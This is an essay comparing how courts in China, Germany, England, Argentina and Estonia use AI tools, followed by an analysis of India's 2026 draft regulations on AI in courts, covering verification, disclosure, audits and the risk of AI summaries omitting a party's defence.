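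Shenzhen's intermediate court has gone furthest in using AI for drafting. In June 2024 it launched an LLM system that, by the court's account, assists with 85 steps between filing and judgment. According to John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li's *How Do Judges Use Large Language Models?* (2024), the judge makes a provisional decision, the LLM writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them.

This order is better for the fourth test of distortion than giving the judge a draft with the outcome already chosen. But a judge who has to write out the reasons for a hunch sometimes finds that they don't hold up, and an LLM that writes a fluent argument for either side may remove that check. In a randomised experiment, Liu and Li found signs that LLM drafting can amplify a decision-maker's existing bias, though only moderately. They did not measure whether cases in Shenzhen ended sooner.

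### Germany's diesel and flight claims

Germany's best-known court tools deal with large numbers of nearly identical lawsuits. After the diesel emissions scandal, car buyers sued manufacturers, and many cases reached the higher regional court in Stuttgart, where Mercedes is based. According to IBM (2024), which built the court's AI tool, OLGA, the court had more than 13,000 open appeals and four panels of judges that handled nothing else.

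The judges had already written standard notices for each category of case. The slow part was sorting appeals into these categories, because they had to search long pleadings for details such as the engine type. OLGA extracts these details and sorts the appeals. The judge still decides each one, but can call up similar appeals and deal with them on the same day.

The state's justice ministry called the OLGA project a success in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Justiz* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2024), its answer to questions from opposition members of the state parliament. The judges estimated that OLGA considerably reduced the time needed to establish what an appeal was about, and that working through the appeals without it would have taken many years.

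These judges know the work and have no product to sell, so their opinion has some value. But some of them had helped to design OLGA, and the answer contains no measured times. The evidence for Codefy, a tool that organises case files at a smaller court in the same state, is even weaker, as it comes from two judges who gave the tool top marks in a questionnaire. The state used such results to win €20 million of the €22 million that the federal parliament's budget committee released in October 2023 for the states' court AI projects.

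A count of finished appeals would not show what OLGA achieved either, because the law changed while the judges were using it. In 2023 the European Court of Justice made it easier for diesel owners to win compensation, and Germany's highest civil court followed. A ruling like that can lead thousands of people to settle or withdraw at once. It can also make a standard notice wrong. If a template for 3,000 appeals contains a bad paragraph, the court has to find and correct every notice that used it, rather than just one.

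Frauke does similar work for Frankfurt's local court, which gets thousands of claims a year from air passengers because of the city's airport. European law sets the compensation for a long delay at €250, €400 or €600, mostly according to distance. Frauke extracts facts such as the flight number and the length of the delay, and helps the judge assemble a judgment from passages the court has used before. The court uses it partly to keep up with companies that file many of these claims in bulk with automatically generated text.

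Flight claims suit this approach unusually well. Two passengers on the same late flight should nearly always get the same result, and treating them alike is fairer as well as faster. Frauke can still go wrong if one of them missed a connection and the other didn't. Hesse, the state that runs the court, does not seem to have published a comparison of how long judges take with and without Frauke.

### England's Crown Court

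The Crown Court in England and Wales had 79,619 open cases in September 2025, and the backlog was at a record high a year later. Its bottleneck is very different from Stuttgart's, because a contested trial needs a judge, a jury, a courtroom, lawyers for both sides and all the witnesses at the same time. For years the government limited the number of days judges could sit, and there are too few criminal barristers.

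The Ministry of Justice published an *AI Action Plan for Justice* in July 2025. It covers transcription, search and writing tools for staff, and tools for scheduling hearings, which two Crown Courts are piloting. The plan's most concrete result comes from the probation service, where the ministry claims that automatic transcription roughly halved the time officers in early pilots spent on notes. That should give officers more time with offenders, but it won't make trials happen sooner.

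Judges can also use Microsoft's Copilot. In 2025 a tax tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used it to summarise documents for a decision he made on paper, without a hearing. He said he had checked the summaries and that the decision was his own. An LLM can probably save the most time in English cases decided this way, because everything the judge needs is already in the file.

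By late 2026, the government had not published an estimate of how much any AI tool had shortened the wait for a Crown Court trial. That is disappointing after so many announcements, but unsurprising, because none of the tools increases the number of barristers or courtrooms.

### Prometea and the "robot judge"

Prometea, a smaller programme often mentioned in articles about AI in court, drafts legal opinions on repetitive matters such as housing claims against the city of Buenos Aires. The city's public prosecutor's office launched it in 2017. An official answers a few questions, and the software finds similar past cases and fills in a template. In a 2020 study published by the Inter-American Development Bank, the office's output rose from 130 cases a month to 490, and the time taken by one kind of case fell from 167 days to 38.

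A near-fourfold increase is possible for work this repetitive. But the numbers came from the prosecutor's office that built the tool, and there was no comparison office without it. They also count the prosecutor's opinions, which headlines misreported as Prometea deciding cases in seconds. The court still had to decide each case afterwards.

Estonia's "robot judge" never existed. In 2019 the magazine Wired reported that the country was designing one to decide small claims of up to €7,000, and the story spread worldwide. Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that there had never been such a project.

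Estonia has a fast electronic procedure for simple debts of up to €8,000. The creditor files an online form, software handles most of the routine steps, and the court sends the debtor a proposal to pay. If the debtor objects in time, the case leaves the fast procedure. Otherwise the court issues a payment order. The procedure needs almost no AI, because the court doesn't weigh evidence unless the debtor objects. It also depends on reliable addresses. In a country where many summonses never arrive, it would produce payment orders against people who did not know they owed anything.

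### What the better results share

| Programme | What held cases up | What the tool does | Reported change | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICTOR, Brazil | Reading appeals to find their theme | Suggests the theme | 44 minutes to 5 seconds per appeal | The court's own data |
| MARIA, Brazil | Writing summaries | Drafts them | No time measured; 2 of 17 headnotes adequate without editing | Burgos, at a university |
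| Internet courts, China | Rising filings | Move the whole case online | About half the usual duration | Supreme People's Court |
| OLGA, Germany | Sorting near-identical appeals | Extracts facts and groups appeals | "Considerable" saving | Judges' estimates, through the ministry |
| Crown Court, England | Too few sitting days and lawyers | Transcribes, searches, helps with scheduling | None published | Nobody yet |
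| Prometea, Argentina | Repetitive legal opinions | Fills in templates | 130 to 490 cases a month | The office that built it |

None of these time savings comes from an independent trial, so readers can't use the table to rank the tools. But the more believable claims involve digital records, cases that repeat the same few questions, and tasks narrow enough for a person to check quickly, such as finding an engine type. When cases repeat the same questions, courts can reuse one good template thousands of times. Baden-Württemberg had almost finished giving every court electronic files when its ministry reported on OLGA, and the ministry stressed that the tools could not work without them.

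The courts in the German and Chinese examples also have the advantage of being able to reach the defendant. Mercedes, an airline or an online shop has a legal department and a known address. Once the pleadings are in, the court mainly lacks time to read them, and AI can do some of the reading.

### Which of these conditions do Indian trial courts meet?

Indian trial courts handle many repetitive cases, such as bounced cheques, road accidents and traffic fines, and any court can choose a narrow task for AI. The availability of digital records varies by state, from Kerala, where nearly all new cases are filed electronically, to Uttar Pradesh, where almost none are.

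In the bounced-cheque cases that Mohapatra and colleagues followed, getting both sides to court took over three times as long as everything after it. Even a perfect Indian copy of OLGA would help only with the later, shorter stage. Cheque cases are as repetitive as diesel claims, but each has a different accused to bring to court, who may have moved or be hiding.

Road accident claims are a better candidate. The main opponent is usually an insurance company, which is easy to find, and the Supreme Court has set out a formula for compensation. Suppose a man of 32 who earned Rs 15,000 a month dies and leaves a wife and two children. The tribunal deducts a third for what he would have spent on himself, and multiplies the remaining Rs 1.2 lakh a year by 16, the multiplier for his age. That gives Rs 19.2 lakh, before additions for future pay rises and funeral costs. Software could find the age,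 income and number of dependants in the file, show the judge the pages they came from, and do the arithmetic.

If the software read the income as Rs 13,000, the family would lose more than Rs 2.5 lakh, and the insurer would have no reason to point out the error. The tribunal should therefore send the extracted figures, which are easy to check, to both sides before the award. It would still have to find the driver and the owner, and in the sample's accident cases, too, most of the time went on getting the parties to court. India's High Courts fit the German pattern better because they have large groups of similar cases against the government, but they have only a small share of the national backlog.

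Brazil's biggest success would be easier to copy than any of the software. Indian governments could look for their own stale cases, such as petty prosecutions in which nobody has found the accused for ten years, and withdraw those not worth pursuing. The Brazilian rule works because the state gives up its own claims. If an Indian court applied it to private disputes, it could dismiss the cloth supplier's case because the process server had failed to find the tailor.

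## What rules keep assistance from becoming decision?

India has no binding national rules on how its courts use AI, although several courts already rely on it. The Supreme Court of India published draft regulations on 3 June 2026 that would apply to every court and tribunal in the country. The Supreme Court's notice *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) moved the deadline for comments from 20 June to 15 July.

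The regulations were still a draft on 24 November, according to Jagran's Hindi report on AI in Indian courts (2026). IANS's *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (2026) reports that former Chief Justice D.Y. Chandrachud also described them as a draft four days later. Even after the Supreme Court adopts them, they will bind a state's courts only from a date that the Chief Justice of its High Court chooses. Without a time limit, a High Court could postpone that date indefinitely. National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) proposes a limit of 24 months.

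### From Kerala's policy to a national draft

In July 2025, the Kerala High Court became the first in India to write rules limiting how courts use AI. Its policy lets district judges use AI for administrative work and research but not to reach a decision, and they must always review the output. Courts must also record each use and how the result was checked. The Gujarat High Court's stricter policy bars AI from judicial reasoning and from drafting orders and judgments, so a judge there could not have an LLM draft even a routine ruling.

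In November 2025, the Supreme Court's White Paper, by Bhaskar and colleagues, recommended that courts set up AI ethics committees, prefer secure in-house software, disclose their use of AI, keep audit trails and train judges. The draft regulations would make many of these recommendations binding.

Meanwhile the Supreme Court was dealing with orders that relied on invented precedents. It ruled in a 2026 bank case that a decision based on such material "is no decision at all". Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R quote the ruling in *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations*, written for the Alternative Law Forum, an Indian group that provides subsidised legal help.

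### What the draft permits and forbids

Every permitted use needs written approval in advance, and officers have to supervise it. The amount of checking varies a lot between uses.

| Use of AI | Status in the draft | Check on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing hearings | Permitted | An officer certifies that the text is accurate |
| Translating orders and pleadings | Permitted | A person compares it with the original |
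| Legal research and summaries | Permitted | A general duty of "reasonable care" |
| Listing, scheduling and defect checks | Permitted | None for individual results, if the tool is certified as reliable |
| Scoring a person's risk, including for bail | Forbidden | |
| Predicting how a dispute will end | Forbidden | |
| Reaching a judgment by AI alone | Forbidden | |

An officer can also skip verifying any tool's output by recording reasons in writing. The draft does not limit those reasons, so a judge could presumably write "heavy workload" in every case. The best argument for the exception is urgency. If a petition to free someone from unlawful detention arrives at night in a language the judge can't read, an unchecked machine translation may be better than waiting until morning. But that would justify only a narrow exception for emergencies, with a check the next day. National Law University,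 Jodhpur would delete the exception and let only certified clerical tools go unchecked.

The draft bans judgments reached "alone" or "solely" on the basis of AI output. A judge who reads a judgment written by an LLM, glances at one invoice and signs has arguably not relied solely on AI. The draft also rightly requires "independent judicial evaluation" of AI output on questions the judge has to decide. But National Law University, Jodhpur points out that the list of permitted uses leaves it unclear whether human oversight means an independent assessment or just formal approval.

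Other bans may be too broad. The draft forbids courts to use AI to predict the future behaviour of parties, witnesses or lawyers, and its definition of risk scoring includes the chance that someone will fail to appear in court. This would rule out software that predicts who will be jailed or refused bail, such as the bail system that Srivastava and colleagues built. It would probably also stop a court from predicting that a police officer will miss a trial, even if a clerk would only use the prediction to ring the police station. The draft permits AI scheduling but seems to forbid one of the predictions that would make it useful. A narrower rule could let courts use predictions of absence to send reminders and plan the day, but forbid them to use those predictions against the person in a ruling.

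### Approval, disclosure and errors

Under the draft, a new permanent body of judges, officials and outside experts would approve AI tools for the Supreme Court, and a committee of at least three judges would approve them for each High Court. Before approving a tool, both bodies must see an assessment of its training data, its risks of bias and hallucination, and what happens when it causes harm. They may also order a test in an isolated system whose results affect no real case. The draft sets no minimum accuracy.

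The court must audit approved tools itself at least once a year, and can't share source code or data with an outside auditor. Secrecy makes sense for sensitive case files, but an outsider can test a translation tool without seeing its code, by giving it 500 sentences and checking the results. National Law University, Jodhpur suggests allowing vetted auditors to do this kind of testing. It also warns that a yearly audit means little for a model that its supplier updates every week, and proposes that any significant update cancel the approval until the court has reassessed the tool.

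Courts must tell the parties when an AI tool "materially assists" with something that may affect how their case proceeds. Parties must declare their own use of AI when they file documents, and a judge can ask them how they checked it, but they have no right to ask the judge the same question. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* points out that it is unclear whether a party must declare even a word processor's grammar suggestions, and that the declaration could give the registry one more reason to object to an urgent filing.

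When a tool makes an error with possible legal consequences, the supervising officer must immediately report it to the court's AI secretariat, which must begin remedial measures and record the incident. High Courts would share what they learn, which is sensible because the same tool may be running in several states. But the draft doesn't require anyone to tell the person whose case the error affected. It creates a right to apply for a remedy only if the harm came from a forbidden use. For errors in permitted uses, people have to rely on existing remedies, such as an appeal.

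### The objections

Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R fear that courts will come to depend on private companies, probably foreign ones, for research, transcription and case management. Judges would still sign the judgments, but companies that answer to shareholders would design and update the systems behind them. Mrudula and Harikrishnan want public bodies to build the software instead.

The draft's best answer is its list of compulsory contract terms. Suppliers can't train their models on court data without permission, must let the court inspect the system, and must keep sensitive files on the court's own servers or an approved national cloud. Courts have long relied on private publishers for law reports without losing their independence. Public development has risks too, since SUPACE was still experimental nearly five years after its launch.

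Only the judge may see an AI summary of the file, whereas a published law report is the same for everyone and a lawyer can challenge it in open court. The contract terms also don't require a supplier to help the court move to a competitor. If Kerala's courts have recorded testimony with one product for five years, a threat to cancel the contract won't be very convincing. Requiring the supplier to hand over the records in a standard format, and testing a rival product every year, would do more for judicial independence than another confidentiality clause.

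The draft also creates a presumption in favour of adopting AI, and requires written reasons for restricting or refusing a tool. A High Court as cautious as Gujarat's would have to justify its restrictions. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R want to remove this presumption because no study has shown that the tools improve Indian justice. They are right, and a neutral rule would have no drawback. Defenders of the presumption can point out that delay harms people too, and that courts have to look only for tools that "demonstrably" reduce it or bring other benefits. In its ordinary sense, "demonstrably" would require evidence first, and hardly any Indian tool would qualify. But the same sentence contains a presumption in favour of adoption "unless proved otherwise", which puts the burden of proof on the sceptics.

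The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, which represents the lawyers entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court, objects that the draft requires explainable AI but also allows opaque systems under closer scrutiny. According to LiveLaw, the association argues that today's AI can't really explain how it reaches its outputs, and wants to ban opaque systems from high-risk work. The draft already forbids opaque or unexplainable AI wherever it may materially affect someone's rights. Taken literally, this ban could rule out speech recognition in a murder trial, since nobody can trace how a neural network turned a sound into a word.

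A better rule would allow only output that a person can check. A clerk can compare a transcript with the audio, or a date with the page it came from, without knowing how the software works. An LLM's explanation of its own reasoning may be fluent and wrong, so it is much less useful than a link to the right page. The rule would still exclude a predicted bail decision, because there is no source to compare it with.

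The association also wants to restrict administrative uses that affect the result of a case, such as listing urgent matters. Eklavya Dwivedi, a Supreme Court advocate, disagrees. He told Supreme Court Observer that software would apply the same scrutiny to every case and could make listing more transparent than leaving it to one office's discretion. He also warned that the software would have only the pleadings, which often give a one-sided account. Both positions are reasonable and support the same rule. Software may list cases by published criteria, but everyone should have a quick way to have a person review the result, even if the task is called "administrative".

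Finally, the association doubts that the Supreme Court can impose the regulations, because the Constitution lets it make rules for its own procedure and gives High Courts separate powers. Letting each High Court choose when to adopt them partly answers this objection, but a litigant's protection could then vary by state.

### Europe, Brazil and the United States

The European Union's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. It exempts purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments. LegRAA would probably be high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems have to test their accuracy, build in automatic logs and design them so that a person can disregard the output. The people overseeing a system also have to be made aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed that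 year to postpone them to 2 December 2027, so there is no experience yet of how well they work.

Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025, and its rules already apply. They ban systems that leave no room for human review and systems that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crime. They class drafting help as low-risk if a judge supervises it and settles the final text. That classification seems too relaxed, given how often MARIA's headnotes misstated the core of a ruling in Burgos's test.

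Brazilian judges can choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped to write it, but the court's system must record the use automatically. This gives auditors data, but the losing party may never learn that AI was used. India's draft is stronger on telling the parties, but its main text does not require an automatic record of each use. Courts need to tell the parties and keep automatic records.

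In the United States, federal courts have interim guidance from July 2025 that advises against delegating core judicial functions to AI and leaves individual courts to write their own policies. A proposed federal Rule 707, published in August 2025, would have required machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability standard for expert witnesses when no expert presents it. That proposal has stalled, and it wouldn't have covered a judge's own use of AI.

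### Why a signature is weak evidence

All these systems depend on a person who decides and signs. The signature is easy to verify, but it doesn't prove that the judge made the decision, because a judge can sign after reading the whole file or only the software's summary.

At two minutes a page, a 60-page file takes two hours to read, about three times the 39 minutes a year that the average district judge has for each case. Judges cope by spending much more time on some cases than on others. They will be most tempted to rely on a summary in the cases that would otherwise get the least attention, where anyone is unlikely to notice an error in it. LiveLaw reports that the advocates' association similarly says heavy workloads lead judges and staff to defer to machines.

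Written reasons used to be better evidence than a signature because somebody had to think to write them. An LLM can now produce several pages of reasons for either side, so a long judgment no longer shows that the judge worked through the arguments.

Training would help a little, but it would not give a judge who has only four minutes any more time. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R cite a 2024 UNESCO survey in which 44% of judges used tools such as ChatGPT for work, while only 9% of judicial officers had received any training or information on AI. The draft would make training compulsory.

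### How to test whether a judge decided

Courts could look for better evidence in several ways, each with its own weakness.

| Check | What it can reveal | How it can fail | Does the draft require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of how often judges override the tool | Judges who never change anything | A very accurate tool also leads to few changes | No |
| Blind second decision in random cases | Whether the tool changes results | Judges disagree with each other anyway | No |
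| Notice to the parties | Mistakes that only a party would recognise | Some parties can't read or answer it | Yes, but only of the tool's use |
| Right to have the output set aside | Whether the ruling stands without it | People have to know about the mistake | No; there is a remedy only for forbidden uses |
| Published error rates | Which tools and languages are unsafe | An average can hide one bad group | No, only a yearly summary of audits and incidents |

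An override log, which records when judges change a draft, is inexpensive to keep but easy to misread. Suppose software drafts 1,000 routine orders and judges change the substance of ten. The judges may have caught every wrong draft, or 50 may have been wrong and they missed 40. The log would look the same either way, so the court also needs independent lawyers to check a random sample of the drafts for mistakes. A target for overrides would be a bad idea, because judges would start changing correct drafts.

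Logs can also threaten judicial independence. If the officials who decide promotions can see that a judge often rejects the software's advice, the judge may stop rejecting it, as critics fear has happened in China. India's draft bans continuous monitoring of judges unless a law specifically authorises it, and logs on individual judges might break that rule. Courts should publish override rates for a tool or a district, but withhold individual judges' rates from anyone who controls their careers.

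Blind re-decision gives stronger evidence. The court first decides by lot which cases the tool will help with. It then takes a random sample from each group and gives each file to a second judge, without the tool's output or the first judge's ruling. Suppose the second judge disagrees in 30 of 200 cases decided without the tool and in 48 of 200 decided with it. The rate of disagreement is 15% without the tool, and the tool seems to have added nine percentage points. With samples of this size, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 points, so a small court would need to run the test for longer. If each file takes half an hour, the test takes 200 hours, or about 33 working days for one judge. A High Court could spare that time, but a single district would struggle to.

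More disagreement doesn't prove that the tool made the decisions worse, since the tool may have helped the first judges notice something the second judges missed. A panel of senior judges could read the 48 files where the two rulings differed and decide which ruling was better. The court would also have to settle in advance what happens to a litigant whose first ruling is wrong, and the fairest answer is to run the test before the court issues its orders.

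### When a summary leaves out a defence

The cloth supplier's claim against the tailor shows how much depends on the parties. Suppose the tailor spends most of his 20-page written defence complaining about the quality of the cloth, but on page 14 he says he has already paid one lakh of the three lakh rupees in cash, and he attaches a receipt. An AI summary describes the complaint accurately but omits the payment. The judge reads the summary, looks at the invoices, finds nothing wrong with the cloth, and orders the tailor to pay all three lakh.

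The draft regulations allowed AI to summarise the file if the High Court had approved the tool. The judge had to take reasonable care to verify the summary, but the draft doesn't define reasonable care, as Supreme Court Observer points out. If it means checking each sentence against the file, the summary passes, because every sentence is true. The judge could find the omission only by reading the full defence, which is the work the summary was meant to save. The judge could also have skipped the check by recording a reason.

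The court should have told the tailor that it used the tool, but it didn't have to show him the summary. If he had seen it, he would probably have spotted the missing payment within a minute. The supplier's lawyer might have spotted it too, but had no reason to mention it.

The omission almost certainly counts as an "AI incident", which the draft defines to include an erroneous output that causes financial harm. But the officer supervising the tool must report it, and may never notice it. If the officer does report it, the secretariat must begin remedial measures, but it doesn't have to inform the tailor or reopen his case.

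He also can't easily use the draft's remedy, because summarising is allowed. He would have to argue that the judge relied solely on AI, but the judge had looked at the invoices. If the summary had invented a precedent and the judge had relied on it, the Supreme Court's ruling in the bank case would give him a strong argument that the decision was void. A missing defence is just as serious for him, but he has to appeal in the ordinary way. A court's failure to consider it is a good ground for appeal, provided he understands what happened and can pay a lawyer to argue it.

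The judge's list of the points in dispute is a partial safeguard against incomplete summaries, because the parties can ask for corrections to the list. If the judge writes it from the pleadings, "Has the defendant paid one lakh?" will be on it, and a later summary that omits that question will look incomplete. The safeguard disappears if the judge uses the same summary to write the list.

The simplest fix would be to send both sides the summary a week before the final arguments and ask what is missing. If the tailor replies "page 14", the judge should have to set the summary aside on that point, read the page and rule on the payment in the judgment. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R write that some of their clients can't read and struggle with basic phone use. For such people, a clerk should read out the list of defences in court and ask whether it is complete, which would take a few minutes.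 The court should also publish how often its summaries leave out a defence in each language, so that judges know when they can't rely on one.
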